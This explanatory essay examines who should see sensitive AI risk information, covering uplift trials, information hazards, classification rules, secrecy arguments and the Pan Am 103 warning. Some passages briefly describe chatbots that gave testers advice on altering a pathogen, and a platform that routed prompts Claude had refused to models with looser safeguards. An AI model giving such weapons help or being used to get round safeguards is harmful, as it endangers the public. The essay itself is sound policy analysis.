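# Who should see sensitive information about AI risk: tiered access, secrecy and public participation

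## What counts as sensitive risk information, and how access to it is tiered

Under tiered access, some people get all the information about a danger, others get a summary, and everyone else gets only a warning or nothing. Governments handle military secrets this way, and people in aviation, chemical safety, biology and software security have developed their own versions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face the same problem because they test their models for dangerous abilities, and a detailed record of such a test can help someone who wants to do harm. These companies hold risk information, meaning assessments, test results, incident reports and warnings that show how something could cause serious harm. A tier is a group of recipients who get the same level of detail under the same conditions.

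An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that the developer Anthropic ran on acquiring biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In 2026 Anthropic reported a "virology protocol uplift trial" in the system card (the published record of a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models*, a companion page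 to that summary, reports Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview had likely crossed the company's "CB-1" threshold, the point at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

Suppose that the full record of the virology trial, with every prompt, transcript and grader's note, reached five readers.

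Anthropic's own staff would use the transcripts to fix safeguards, because they show which steps the model helped with and therefore what a safety classifier (software that detects and blocks dangerous requests) has to catch. A government tester would want to rerun the trial, perhaps on several companies' models, and the average of 4.3 is useless for that without the prompts and the rubric.

A rival developer could put the file to good use by checking its own model for the same weakness. This matters because people whom one company turns away go to the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes an intermediary platform that passed prompts rejected by Claude to models with looser safeguards. The rival could also use the file merely for profit, copying Anthropic's testing methods to save the expense of inventing its own.

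A journalist would look for a claim the public can use and someone accountable for it. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies took their findings to the New York Times. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, described a chatbot that explained how to alter a known pathogen to resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a major transit system. The company added safeguards after his testing, but he thought they were insufficient. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) retells this without naming the pathogen or the transit system, which readers don't need to know to understand the story.

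An attacker wants the prompts that worked and the steps where the model gave good help, and has little use for the average score or the company's conclusions.

Tiered access is needed because testers and attackers want the same information. Cutting the dangerous passages before publication would also remove what testers need. A tiered system therefore has to decide who can read the material as well as which material is sensitive.

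Sorting risk information too coarsely can leave people with a badly lopsided picture. With AI and viruses, this would happen to somebody who saw only models' test scores or only the result of a laboratory trial. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, on which leading experts averaged 22% and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The same article describes a randomised trial, published in February 2026 by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus in a real laboratory. Four people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The trial used older models than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't settle what that model could do.

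### Reasons for withholding

A developer or agency might withhold information about AI risk because publishing it would help someone harm the public. It might have national security reasons, which overlap with public safety but also cover information that poses no direct danger to the public, such as the identity of an intelligence source. It might want to protect trade secrets, or to limit its legal exposure if a regulator or plaintiff could use the information against it. It might also want to avoid embarrassment.

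Secrecy protects different parties depending on the information. Withholding a working method for growing a virus protects the public, while hiding the fact that a company skipped a safety test protects the company, quite possibly at the public's expense.

In real documents, there are often several reasons to withhold the same sentence. For example, a sentence might record that a biology classifier missed 40 of 500 dangerous requests when testers used a certain trick, and that managers had known since March. The trick is dangerous to publish, how the classifier works may be a trade secret, the figure of 40 is embarrassing, and "since March" could matter in court. If the company blacks out the whole sentence, a reader cannot tell which of these was the reason. The company's own staff may not be sure either, since every motive favors redaction and they can always cite the most respectable one.

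Published writing sometimes fails to separate the reasons too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses what might go wrong if outside evaluators could fine-tune models and inspect safety classifiers. Under the single heading of security risks, it lists leaks that would aid adversaries, deliberate misuse by evaluators, and reputational damage if a model's worrying behaviour became public. Only the first two endanger anyone outside the company.

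Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 described five cases of possible biological misuse but withheld the names of institutions, the countries and the specific techniques, according to Business Standard. The reason for withholding the techniques is clear. A country's name contains no biological information, so there must be another reason for withholding it, perhaps a diplomatic or legal one, and that reason may be a good one.

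### Information hazards

Writers on AI risk often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for all of this. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom sets aside false information, whose harms he takes to be mostly obvious.

Bostrom's definition is deliberately broad. He notes that from a criminal's point of view, there is an information hazard in the police learning where he is. *Types of information hazards*, an online digest of his list, includes an "intellectual property hazard" (a rival firm obtains your intellectual property) and an "embarrassment hazard" (damage to reputation). A company that labels a redacted passage an "information hazard" therefore hasn't said who would be hurt. The label also doesn't mean that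 the passage must stay secret. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that the term refers to a risk, not a certain harm, and its author adds in the discussion below the post that information with such a risk may still be worth sharing on balance.

Of more practical use is Bostrom's division by the form in which dangerous information travels.

- A data hazard comes from specific data. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
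- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and the mere demonstration that a thing is possible can encourage others to try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known. There are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to search among them, so a public debate about viral attacks may signal that viruses are a more promising place to look than conventional explosives.

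Redaction works well for data hazards and poorly for idea and attention hazards. In the virology trial, the transcripts are the data hazard, and Anthropic can cut them from what it publishes. If the trial had revealed an unexpected route to a pathogen, even a one-line summary would disclose the whole idea. Redaction can't remove an attention hazard either, because even a warning without details draws attention to the danger.

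SFist reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the experts in the New York Times by saying that the chatbots' outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm. On Bostrom's account, the first claim doesn't establish the second, because selecting the most potent items from a public literature itself helps an attacker. And if the outputs are harmless, the companies can't justify keeping the test transcripts confidential by citing danger to the public.

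Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The parts of a tiered system

Anyone setting up tiered access has to settle what to restrict, who decides, how people qualify for access, what outsiders receive, when the restriction ends and who can review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* finds that US presidents' secrecy orders have typically defined who may classify information, at which levels, who gets access, and how and when secrecy ends. That list omits what outsiders receive and who reviews the decision, though Executive Order 13526 covers both.

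The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) classifies information by the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the official must choose the lower one. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may first classify information, and they must take yearly training that includes how to avoid classifying too much.

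Practice falls short of this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an August 2026 Air Force notice attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials who hold this authority to outdated programs. Officials who classify too little risk being blamed for a leak, and that risk may well influence them more than a training course does.

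A person needs three things to get access: a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Need to know means that the person's task must require the particular information, so a missile analyst with the highest clearance is not entitled to see a file about viruses. In an emergency, an agency head may share information with people who have no clearance to respond to an imminent threat to life, but must keep both the detail and the number of recipients to a minimum.

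How much outsiders can learn varies widely. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified. If the classified portion is small, they should move it to an addendum whenever practicable so that the rest can circulate. At the other extreme, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists.

Every classification needs an end date or an event that ends it, and a leak does not count as such an event. The default is ten years and the usual limit is twenty-five, with exceptions for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

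People with access to classified information may challenge its classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. People without access may request declassification. Either group can appeal to a panel drawn from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and two intelligence and security offices. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the president. All of these reviewers belong to the executive branch, as do the agencies whose secrets they review.

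Much risk information falls below the national security test, and the United States has a second system for it. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to control. Before the programme began, agencies used more than 100 different markings for such material, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) replaced them with a single scheme. Agencies handle "CUI Basic" under uniform rules and "CUI Specified" under the specific rules in the underlying law.

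An official applies the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) label by looking for a law that covers the document, not by estimating the damage disclosure would cause. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but no security clearance. When an agency shares CUI with a company or a state government, it should get a written agreement where feasible, but it doesn't need one for Congress or the courts. Agencies should lift the controls as soon as practicable, but publication requires a separate decision.

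Both systems forbid using secrecy to hide wrongdoing or incompetence. The White House order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The Code of Federal Regulations bars agencies from using the CUI marking to hide illegality, negligence or ineptitude. To support its ban, the order requires officials to give a concise written reason when they classify information, which a reviewer can then test.

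Neither system covers a test result that a developer produces for itself and keeps on its own computers. Classification applies to information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and the CUI rules exclude information that a private body holds in its own systems and did not receive from the government or create on its behalf. Unless another law applies, the developer alone sets all the rules for restricting such information, using contracts instead of clearances. Charnock and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files a visitor opened, on-site reading rooms, and "least privilege" access, which is another name for need to know. These safeguards restrict the reader but don't require the company to give reasons for a restriction, set an end date for it or submit to an appeal.

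### Access to information and access to the model

Many AI companies also tier access to the models themselves. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users through "trusted access" programmes before letting them have advanced capabilities. Anthropic explains on its page for Claude Mythos 5.2 that general availability carries a risk of cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, so it developed its Claude Fable models to release the capabilities of its Mythos models more broadly. A Fable customer can use the model but sees only the risk information that Anthropic publishes, while someone who reads a confidential safety report may have no access to the model it covers.

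Charnock and colleagues distinguish between giving outside evaluators access to a model and giving them information about it. Model access ranges from "black-box", where evaluators can only send queries and read the answers, to "white-box", where they can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Model information covers training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards. Evaluators with only model access can find dangers but cannot tell which ones the company already knew about. If they have only the information, they can look for gaps in the company's argument but must trust its measurements.

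Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order on AI sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government their leading models 30 days before any other organisation gets them. Agencies, meanwhile, build a classified process for deciding which models qualify for review, so a developer's staff without security clearance may never see the criteria, even though the government has access to their model.

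Outsiders can critique a risk finding to some extent by reading alone. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* critiques Anthropic's biological risk finding for a later model. It points out that the newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher "CB-2" threshold, which concerns novel weapons, dated from May 2026. To reach firmer conclusions, the reviewers wanted Anthropic to bring in third parties to build new tests and carry out independent risk assessments.

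Access to a model can also give someone access to sensitive information. Relman learned what a chatbot would tell him about a pathogen by using the chatbot, without needing a confidential report. Once a model is on general sale, keeping its test transcripts secret protects only the information that a determined user couldn't get by asking the model. A developer can still ban a user or strengthen a safeguard, but nobody can take back a protocol that someone has already read. Restrictions on using a model are imperfect too. In one case that Business Standard describes, the operator of a banned network came back with new identities.

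## The arguments for secrecy and for wide access

People argue for limiting access in large part because nobody can take back a disclosure, and for openness largely because mistakes gradually build up inside an organisation when nobody outside can see them.

### Misuse, and disclosure by people who mean well

The most familiar reason for limiting access is that somebody will use the information to do harm. Sometimes just drawing attention to a danger leads someone to pursue it, which is called an attention hazard. Al-Qaeda, for example, began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

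The best reply is that only the harm added by publication should count. If an attacker would have found the method next month anyway, secrecy delays the attacker by one month, and defenders who haven't been told about the method go without it for that month too. The strength of this reply depends on how capable the attackers are. A terrorist group may be far worse at finding weaknesses than the agency that tests for them, in which case the agency's list would help it greatly, but a foreign intelligence service may have had the same list for years.

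Sensitive information can get out too easily even when nobody who holds it wishes anyone harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. His estimate of the benefits was honest, but it was the most favourable in the group. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning people decides for everybody because any one of them can act alone.

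In the model behind this argument, each of N people estimates the value of taking a step, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. A person acts if their estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, nobody should act, but each person has some chance p of making an error large enough to make the step look good. The chance that at least one person acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is biased, since the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The group's average estimate would usually be about right, but the step is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive.

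Bostrom and colleagues take one of their historical examples from nuclear weapons. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that this secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was a mistake. They are more critical of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 to provide "a touch of home".

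The proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity", is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They might pool what they know, although this does not help when the dispute is about whether to share the information. They might discount their own optimism. In a version of the model where good and bad ideas are equally common, a sole decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of an idea's value, while each of four people should act only if their own estimate exceeds 1. Or they might vote and abide by the result even if they still disagree.

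Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, is a hard case for deferring to the majority. Most of his colleagues with clearance to read the papers presumably opposed a leak and would have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. They add that if earlier generations deferred too much to authority, the curse may have done good by pushing the other way.

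The most useful answer is that the people able to leak a secret are an unusual electorate, because an agency chose them partly for their willingness to keep secrets. If the imaginary vote includes outsiders whom the decision affects, a majority might well side with Ellsberg. The argument then favours consulting more people rather than secrecy as such, which is difficult when consulting them means revealing the secret.

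The curse can also keep information secret for too long. When a step needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic person decides, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. The same is true of secrets that several institutions hold jointly. Abazi (2015) notes in *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union* that an outsider who wants such a secret needs the consent of every institution. So a file will tend to come out too late if five agencies must all agree to release it, and too early if any one of them can release it alone.

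### Telling only the defenders

Disclosing information only to people who can defend against a threat could provide most of the benefit of openness with much less of the risk. This works best when a few people can protect everyone else, as when one manufacturer can repair a product that millions use. When people have to protect themselves, for example by leaving a building or refusing a medicine, everyone needs the information, so limited disclosure works badly.

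Somebody also has to draw up the list, a difficulty that came up with the bird flu papers of 2012. The holder of the secret usually does this, but may not know who the defenders are. The scientist with the cure may work in a field nobody thought of. The holder also gains power over the people on the list. Abazi observes that a secret-keeper can disclose information as a favour, and that outside institutions adapt their behaviour to whoever controls their access. An evaluator who hopes to see next year's file therefore has a reason to soften any criticism of this year's.

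Aimed disclosure is still defensible despite these objections, because the alternative may be to tell nobody. But the objections suggest that someone other than the holder of the information should be able to add recipients.

### What each extra reader costs

A longer list adds both defenders and possible leaks. The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration. Its formula is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, except that p now covers every kind of leak, including carelessness, theft and malice.

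Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a file. The chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n, or 9.5% for 20 people and 63.3% for 200. Suppose also that a leak does 100 units of harm if it gives an adversary something they would not otherwise have had. If the adversary has a 60% chance of finding the result anyway, a leak adds 40 units of harm on average.

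| Who has the file | Chance that it gets out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| 200 people | 63.3% | 25.3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 40 |

Increasing the number of readers from 20 to 200 therefore adds a loss of about 21.5. It is worth doing only if the extra 180 readers bring a benefit larger than that, which is about 0.12 each on average.

Each additional reader adds less expected harm than the one before. The twenty-first adds about 0.18 and the two-hundredth only about 0.07, because by then the file has probably leaked already. A tier of 200 can therefore be a poor choice, since it carries well over half the expected harm of full publication while officially giving the public no access.

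The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If better vetting cuts each person's chance of leaking to 0.05%, expanding access from 20 people to 200 raises the expected harm by about 3.4 instead of 21.5. If instead the adversary is 90% likely to find the result anyway, the increase is about 5.4. Someone who wants a wide tier can therefore argue that the safeguards are strong or that the adversary is capable, without denying that leaks happen.

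The model leaves out a lot. Leaks are not independent, because people in one office share the same grievances and computers. A single break-in can expose all their copies at once, while at other times nobody leaks. For a given average p, this clustering makes at least one leak less likely than the formula implies. Recipients also differ, and one careless person may be more dangerous than fifty careful ones. Most importantly, wider access may speed up the fix. If 200 readers close a weakness in half the time that 20 would take, a leak has less time to do damage, so its harm, which the model sets at 100, should fall as the number of readers grows.

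### Kantrowitz on errors that insiders protect

The benefit of extra readers is an input to the calculation, and the physicist Niels Bohr thought it was very large. He said that secrecy was the best weapon of a dictatorship, but that openness should be the weapon of a democracy. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had run a research laboratory, tried to explain how that could be true. His subject was military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, and he defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He granted that openness also helps the adversary, but claimed that it helps the open society more.

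He explains this by distinguishing ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Somebody has to fight those people to get a cherished error corrected. In open science the fight takes place in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project it becomes a struggle for influence, conducted in technical language, which the more senior side usually wins. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors reject an idea would normally try to win support for it elsewhere, and secrecy makes that much harder.

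Kantrowitz applied this point to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The plan would fail if an attacker could release decoys that the defence could not distinguish from warheads. He agreed that the designs of American decoys should stay secret. But the basic science of telling decoys from warheads was also classified, so the public debate consisted of rival authorities interpreting evidence that nobody else could see. He proposed cheap, unclassified research on that basic science by people with no access to the secret programme, who could publish freely because they had no classified information to reveal.

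Kantrowitz drew on a precedent in cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected when a handful of mathematicians around the world published research on codes. Its former director, Bobby Inman, feared that the work would alert other countries to weaknesses in their own systems. Kantrowitz reasoned that if a few outsiders could find weaknesses that foreign governments' secret agencies had missed, they could probably also find ones that the NSA had missed.

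The cryptography example is less one-sided than he made it. The NSA appears to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it, so a secret agency can stay ahead of open research for a long time. The essay has little other evidence. It notes that technology advanced fastest in western Europe and America when those societies were most open, but they differed from the rest of the world in many other ways. Private companies also routinely develop products in secret, often successfully.

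Kantrowitz explained the best-known successes of secrecy, such as the scientific organisations of the Second World War, by arguing that secrecy corrupts slowly. In his view, people recruited into a new body in an emergency bring their honest habits with them, so for a short time the body gets the advantages of secrecy without the decay. If he is right, old secret agencies should be markedly worse than young ones. Agencies that have worked in secret for decades have not obviously collapsed, although outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had.

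Kantrowitz's argument also applies less well to individuals than to states. Two rival states compete for decades, so the benefits of learning faster can outweigh what the other side gains by copying. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and it doesn't matter to him which society learns faster. Kantrowitz accepted that some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, add to a country's strength, and he admitted that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness.

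Even after these objections, there is still a substantial case for wider access. A closed group will be slow to find errors that its leaders have reason to protect, and adding more people who answer to the same leaders won't help much. One reader whose career doesn't depend on those leaders may be more useful for finding such errors than fifty colleagues.

### Consent, and public rules for keeping secrets

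Even if a secret project made no errors, people could still object that it may expose them to a serious risk without asking them. Blog of the APA (2026) divides this objection into two parts: citizens cannot hold officials to account for actions they don't know about, and secrecy excludes them from making the policies that govern them.

Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, starts from the ordinary idea that an agreement doesn't count if one side improperly withheld relevant information. He applies this to the 2003 Iraq war. The US government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked America. Both claims turned out to be false, and the citizens who paid for the war had been unable to check them. On his account, secrecy lets a government leave the public to bear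 the consequences of bad information without being held accountable for them. Chinen concedes that if the government reveals how it gets its intelligence, the intelligence may stop coming, and then neither officials nor citizens will know what is going on.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) offers the most ambitious reply to the argument from consent, which is that people can authorise a way of making decisions without knowing every decision. Someone who thinks a tax is foolish still has to pay it if a legitimate legislature passed it, so the law's binding force doesn't come from its content. The article concludes that a policy can therefore bind people who don't know its content. This holds only while officials stay within limits that citizens have set and somebody can check that they do.

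The argument covers only "shallow" secrets, meaning those that the public knows to exist. A "deep" secret is one whose existence officials also conceal, and no one can obey or object to a restriction they have never heard of. Abazi concludes that an institution can press for disclosure only if it knows that somebody is keeping something from it.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). In a passage that Chinen quotes, he wrote that citizens "cannot evaluate some policies and processes because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". For example, if a tax authority uses a secret formula to choose which returns to audit, the public can't inspect the formula without telling cheats how to avoid an audit. The public can still debate whether the authority should have a secret formula at all, what the formula may take into account,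 and which judge or auditor should examine it. Thompson calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the rule for keeping certain facts secret is itself public and open to challenge.

Thompson also requires that the secrecy be necessary. He argues that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values that count against it, because citizens might choose a policy that publicity would destroy. Necessity alone is too easy to claim, and the public rule gives people something specific to dispute.

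Under the test, Anthropic could withhold the transcripts of its virology trial, but it would have to say publicly that it holds them, what sort of passage it removes, who decides, who can read the full version and how an outsider can object. The US classification order meets much of this standard, since its categories, time limits and appeals are public. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluator doesn't meet it unless the two publish the terms.

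The weak point is that officials can misapply even a reasonable public rule in private, and the public never sees the cases. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, asks how voters could detect this, given that elections work as a check only if citizens have a right to information, and public opinion only if people can form views independently of the government. Someone outside the agency therefore has to read the secret material.

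*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* proposes oversight committees but notes that they often disappoint. Members from the governing party may be reluctant to embarrass a minister, and the committee depends on the agency to hand over the files. The remedies it discusses include giving opposition parties seats, granting the committee power to compel evidence, and letting a small group of overseers pass material to a larger one by vote. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser, whom the article cites, wants the group to be large enough to understand what it hears and influence policy, but small enough to keep leaks unlikely. Publishing old files helps to assign blame, but it usually comes too late to change anything.

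None of this applies neatly to a company. Voters choose a government and can remove it, so they have arguably authorised its secrets, but nobody outside a frontier developer elected its managers. A developer that wants to rely on Thompson's argument therefore needs a legislature or a regulator to set the public rule.

### What secrecy has hidden

Secrecy makes it easy to hide failures, and official bans on using it that way are hard to enforce. Reagan's 1982 classification order had much the same ban as today's order, and Kantrowitz remarked that it "orders criminals not to conceal their crimes". The best reply is that people write more frankly about their own mistakes when they don't expect the report to become public, so a rule that every report must be published may make reports blander. Chinen cites the philosopher Sissela Bok's related point that officials need some privacy to think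 through a plan before they defend it.

British pandemic planning is a good test of that reply. In October 2016 the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The report was candid, concluding that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope. The government did not publish it at the time. The Guardian printed a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released the official version that October, seven months after the first Covid-19 lockdown began.

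In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because planners had concentrated on influenza. It also found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of advice and had not challenged it enough, and that officials had not acted sufficiently on the lessons of earlier exercises. Some of the work that followed Cygnus stalled when the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. The Inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months, unless national security prevents it.

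Secrecy did not necessarily lead to deaths here. The officials who could have acted on the report already had it, and publishing the results of an influenza exercise might simply have produced better plans for influenza. But publication would have let doctors, care-home managers and opposition politicians ask each year, from 2017 onwards, what had become of each recommendation. The usual danger of disclosure was slight. A hostile state might have learned something about weaknesses in British hospitals, but a virus could not exploit the information. Any candour that secrecy allowed inside the government was of little value, because so little action followed from it.

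The evidence about AI developers is more indirect. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies to distinguish four kinds of practice a developer might use to handle unwelcome information about risk.

- Information generation: the company influences which research anyone does and how. It might never commission the test that could go badly.
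- Information visibility: the company controls what its own staff and outsiders get to see.
- Perceived credibility: the company shapes how far people trust the evidence, for instance by casting doubt on an unfavourable study.
- Information acknowledgment: the company avoids recognising a risk, or limits how far it does so.

Tiered access mainly affects visibility. If a developer never ran a test, even a reader with the highest level of access will find no results from it. This seriously limits what any scheme for sharing documents can achieve, and it is a reason to let outsiders propose tests as well as read results. The classification can't show how often AI developers do any of these things, but companies in older industries did them, and Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI developers may have similar incentives.

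They set out seven types of policy response: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessments by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for whistleblowers and others who report risks, wider legal privileges, and compulsory experiments. Compulsory experiments and outside assessments address the problem of tests that were never run, while limits on confidentiality and protection for whistleblowers address the problem of results that were kept hidden.

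A legal privilege normally lets a company keep a document out of court. The usual argument for widening it is that it encourages candour. A company's lawyers may well prefer that nobody write down a fault that could help a future plaintiff. A privilege might get the fault written down, but it would also make the record harder for injured people to use. Whether the benefit outweighs that harm depends on whether a regulator or an outside evaluator can still read the document.

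## Pan Am 103 and the rule against warning only some travellers

Telling only the defenders makes sense when they can protect everyone else. In December 1988 the US government sent a bomb warning to airlines and embassies, largely so that they could protect others, but the embassy in Moscow passed it on to people who could use it only to protect themselves. A week later a bomb destroyed Pan Am 103 on the route named in the warning. The warning turned out to be an unrelated hoax, but anger that only some Americans had received it led Congress to restrict selective warnings by law.

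### The Helsinki call

The fullest account comes from the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which the victims' families had pressed for. On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am aircraft flying from Frankfurt to the United States. The embassy reported this to Washington, and on 7 December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, issued a bulletin. Pan Am had already heard of the threat from a US security officer in Frankfurt. The FAA didn't yet know whether the call was credible, but it issued the bulletin so that other airlines would have an accurate version instead of a rumour.

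On 9 December the State Department forwarded the text to every US diplomatic post in Europe and to some as far away as Singapore and Dakar. The commission conservatively estimated that thousands of government employees saw it. Embassy security officers needed it to work with the local authorities, but many of the other readers had no role in protecting Pan Am.

The bulletin worried staff in Moscow because Pan Am through Frankfurt was their usual way home. Raymond Smith, an embassy official, later testified that he would have wanted his own family to know, and had asked himself what right he had to use the information without sharing it. The embassy did not have the State Department's guidance on such bulletins to hand, so on 13 December it cabled the FAA that it planned to warn its employees. The FAA never replied. On 14 December the embassy posted a notice, with the ambassador's agreement.

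The Los Angeles Times' *Text of State Dept. Warning About Possible Bomb Threat* reproduces the FAA bulletin, which names two alleged plotters and describes how the device would pass between them and then to an unwitting woman in Helsinki. The embassy's notice left out these details and gave the airline, route and dates, the information a traveller needed. It added that the threat was unconfirmed and that any change of plans was up to the individual.

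The Finnish police had dismissed the call by 10 December, four days before the notice went up, because it closely resembled earlier calls to the Israeli embassy in Helsinki. Senior US officials accepted this conclusion but did not tell the FAA, because they feared that airlines would relax their security while other intelligence still pointed to terrorist activity in western Europe. The Moscow staff responsible for the notice did not learn that the call was a hoax until April 1989.

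On 21 December a bomb hidden in a radio cassette player destroyed Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Two days later the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that a notice in the embassy's snack bar had warned Americans in Moscow. It looked to many of the bereaved as though the government had saved its own people and let the other passengers die.

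The commission found little to support this. The notice had gone to American journalists, business people and students in Moscow as well as diplomats, and was available to most of a community of about 2,000. Investigators found one person who had changed plans because of it, a civilian contractor booked to fly on 16 December. Pan Am's records showed no unusual pattern of cancellations, and 31 US government personnel died on Flight 103. Every government that investigated the call concluded that it was unrelated to the bombing. In 2001 a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the attack.

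The unequal warning still mattered, because the officials who posted it believed the threat might be real. Had it been real, a student in Moscow would have had a chance to change flights that a student in London didn't have. Whether the embassy acted fairly can't depend on whether the threat was real, since nobody there knew that at the time.

A far more relevant warning had gone only to the defenders, who made poor use of it. In October 1988 West German police seized a Toshiba radio cassette player from a Palestinian group and found that it was a bomb. On 18 November the FAA described the device to airlines, warned that X-rays would probably miss it, and told them to rigorously match every checked bag to a passenger. Pan Am's security chief for West Germany found the bulletin ten days later, when he returned from holiday. He gave it to the company's security contractor and did not find out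 what the contractor did with it. By then Pan Am had stopped matching bags from other airlines' flights to passengers and was only X-raying them. The FAA had no procedure for checking what airlines did with its bulletins.

Passengers couldn't inspect the hold, so publishing that bulletin might not have helped them directly, but it might have led a journalist or a rival airline to ask whether Pan Am was matching bags to passengers. The commission thought the bombing "may well have been preventable", though it could not say with certainty that any particular procedure would have stopped it.

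### The rule against a double standard

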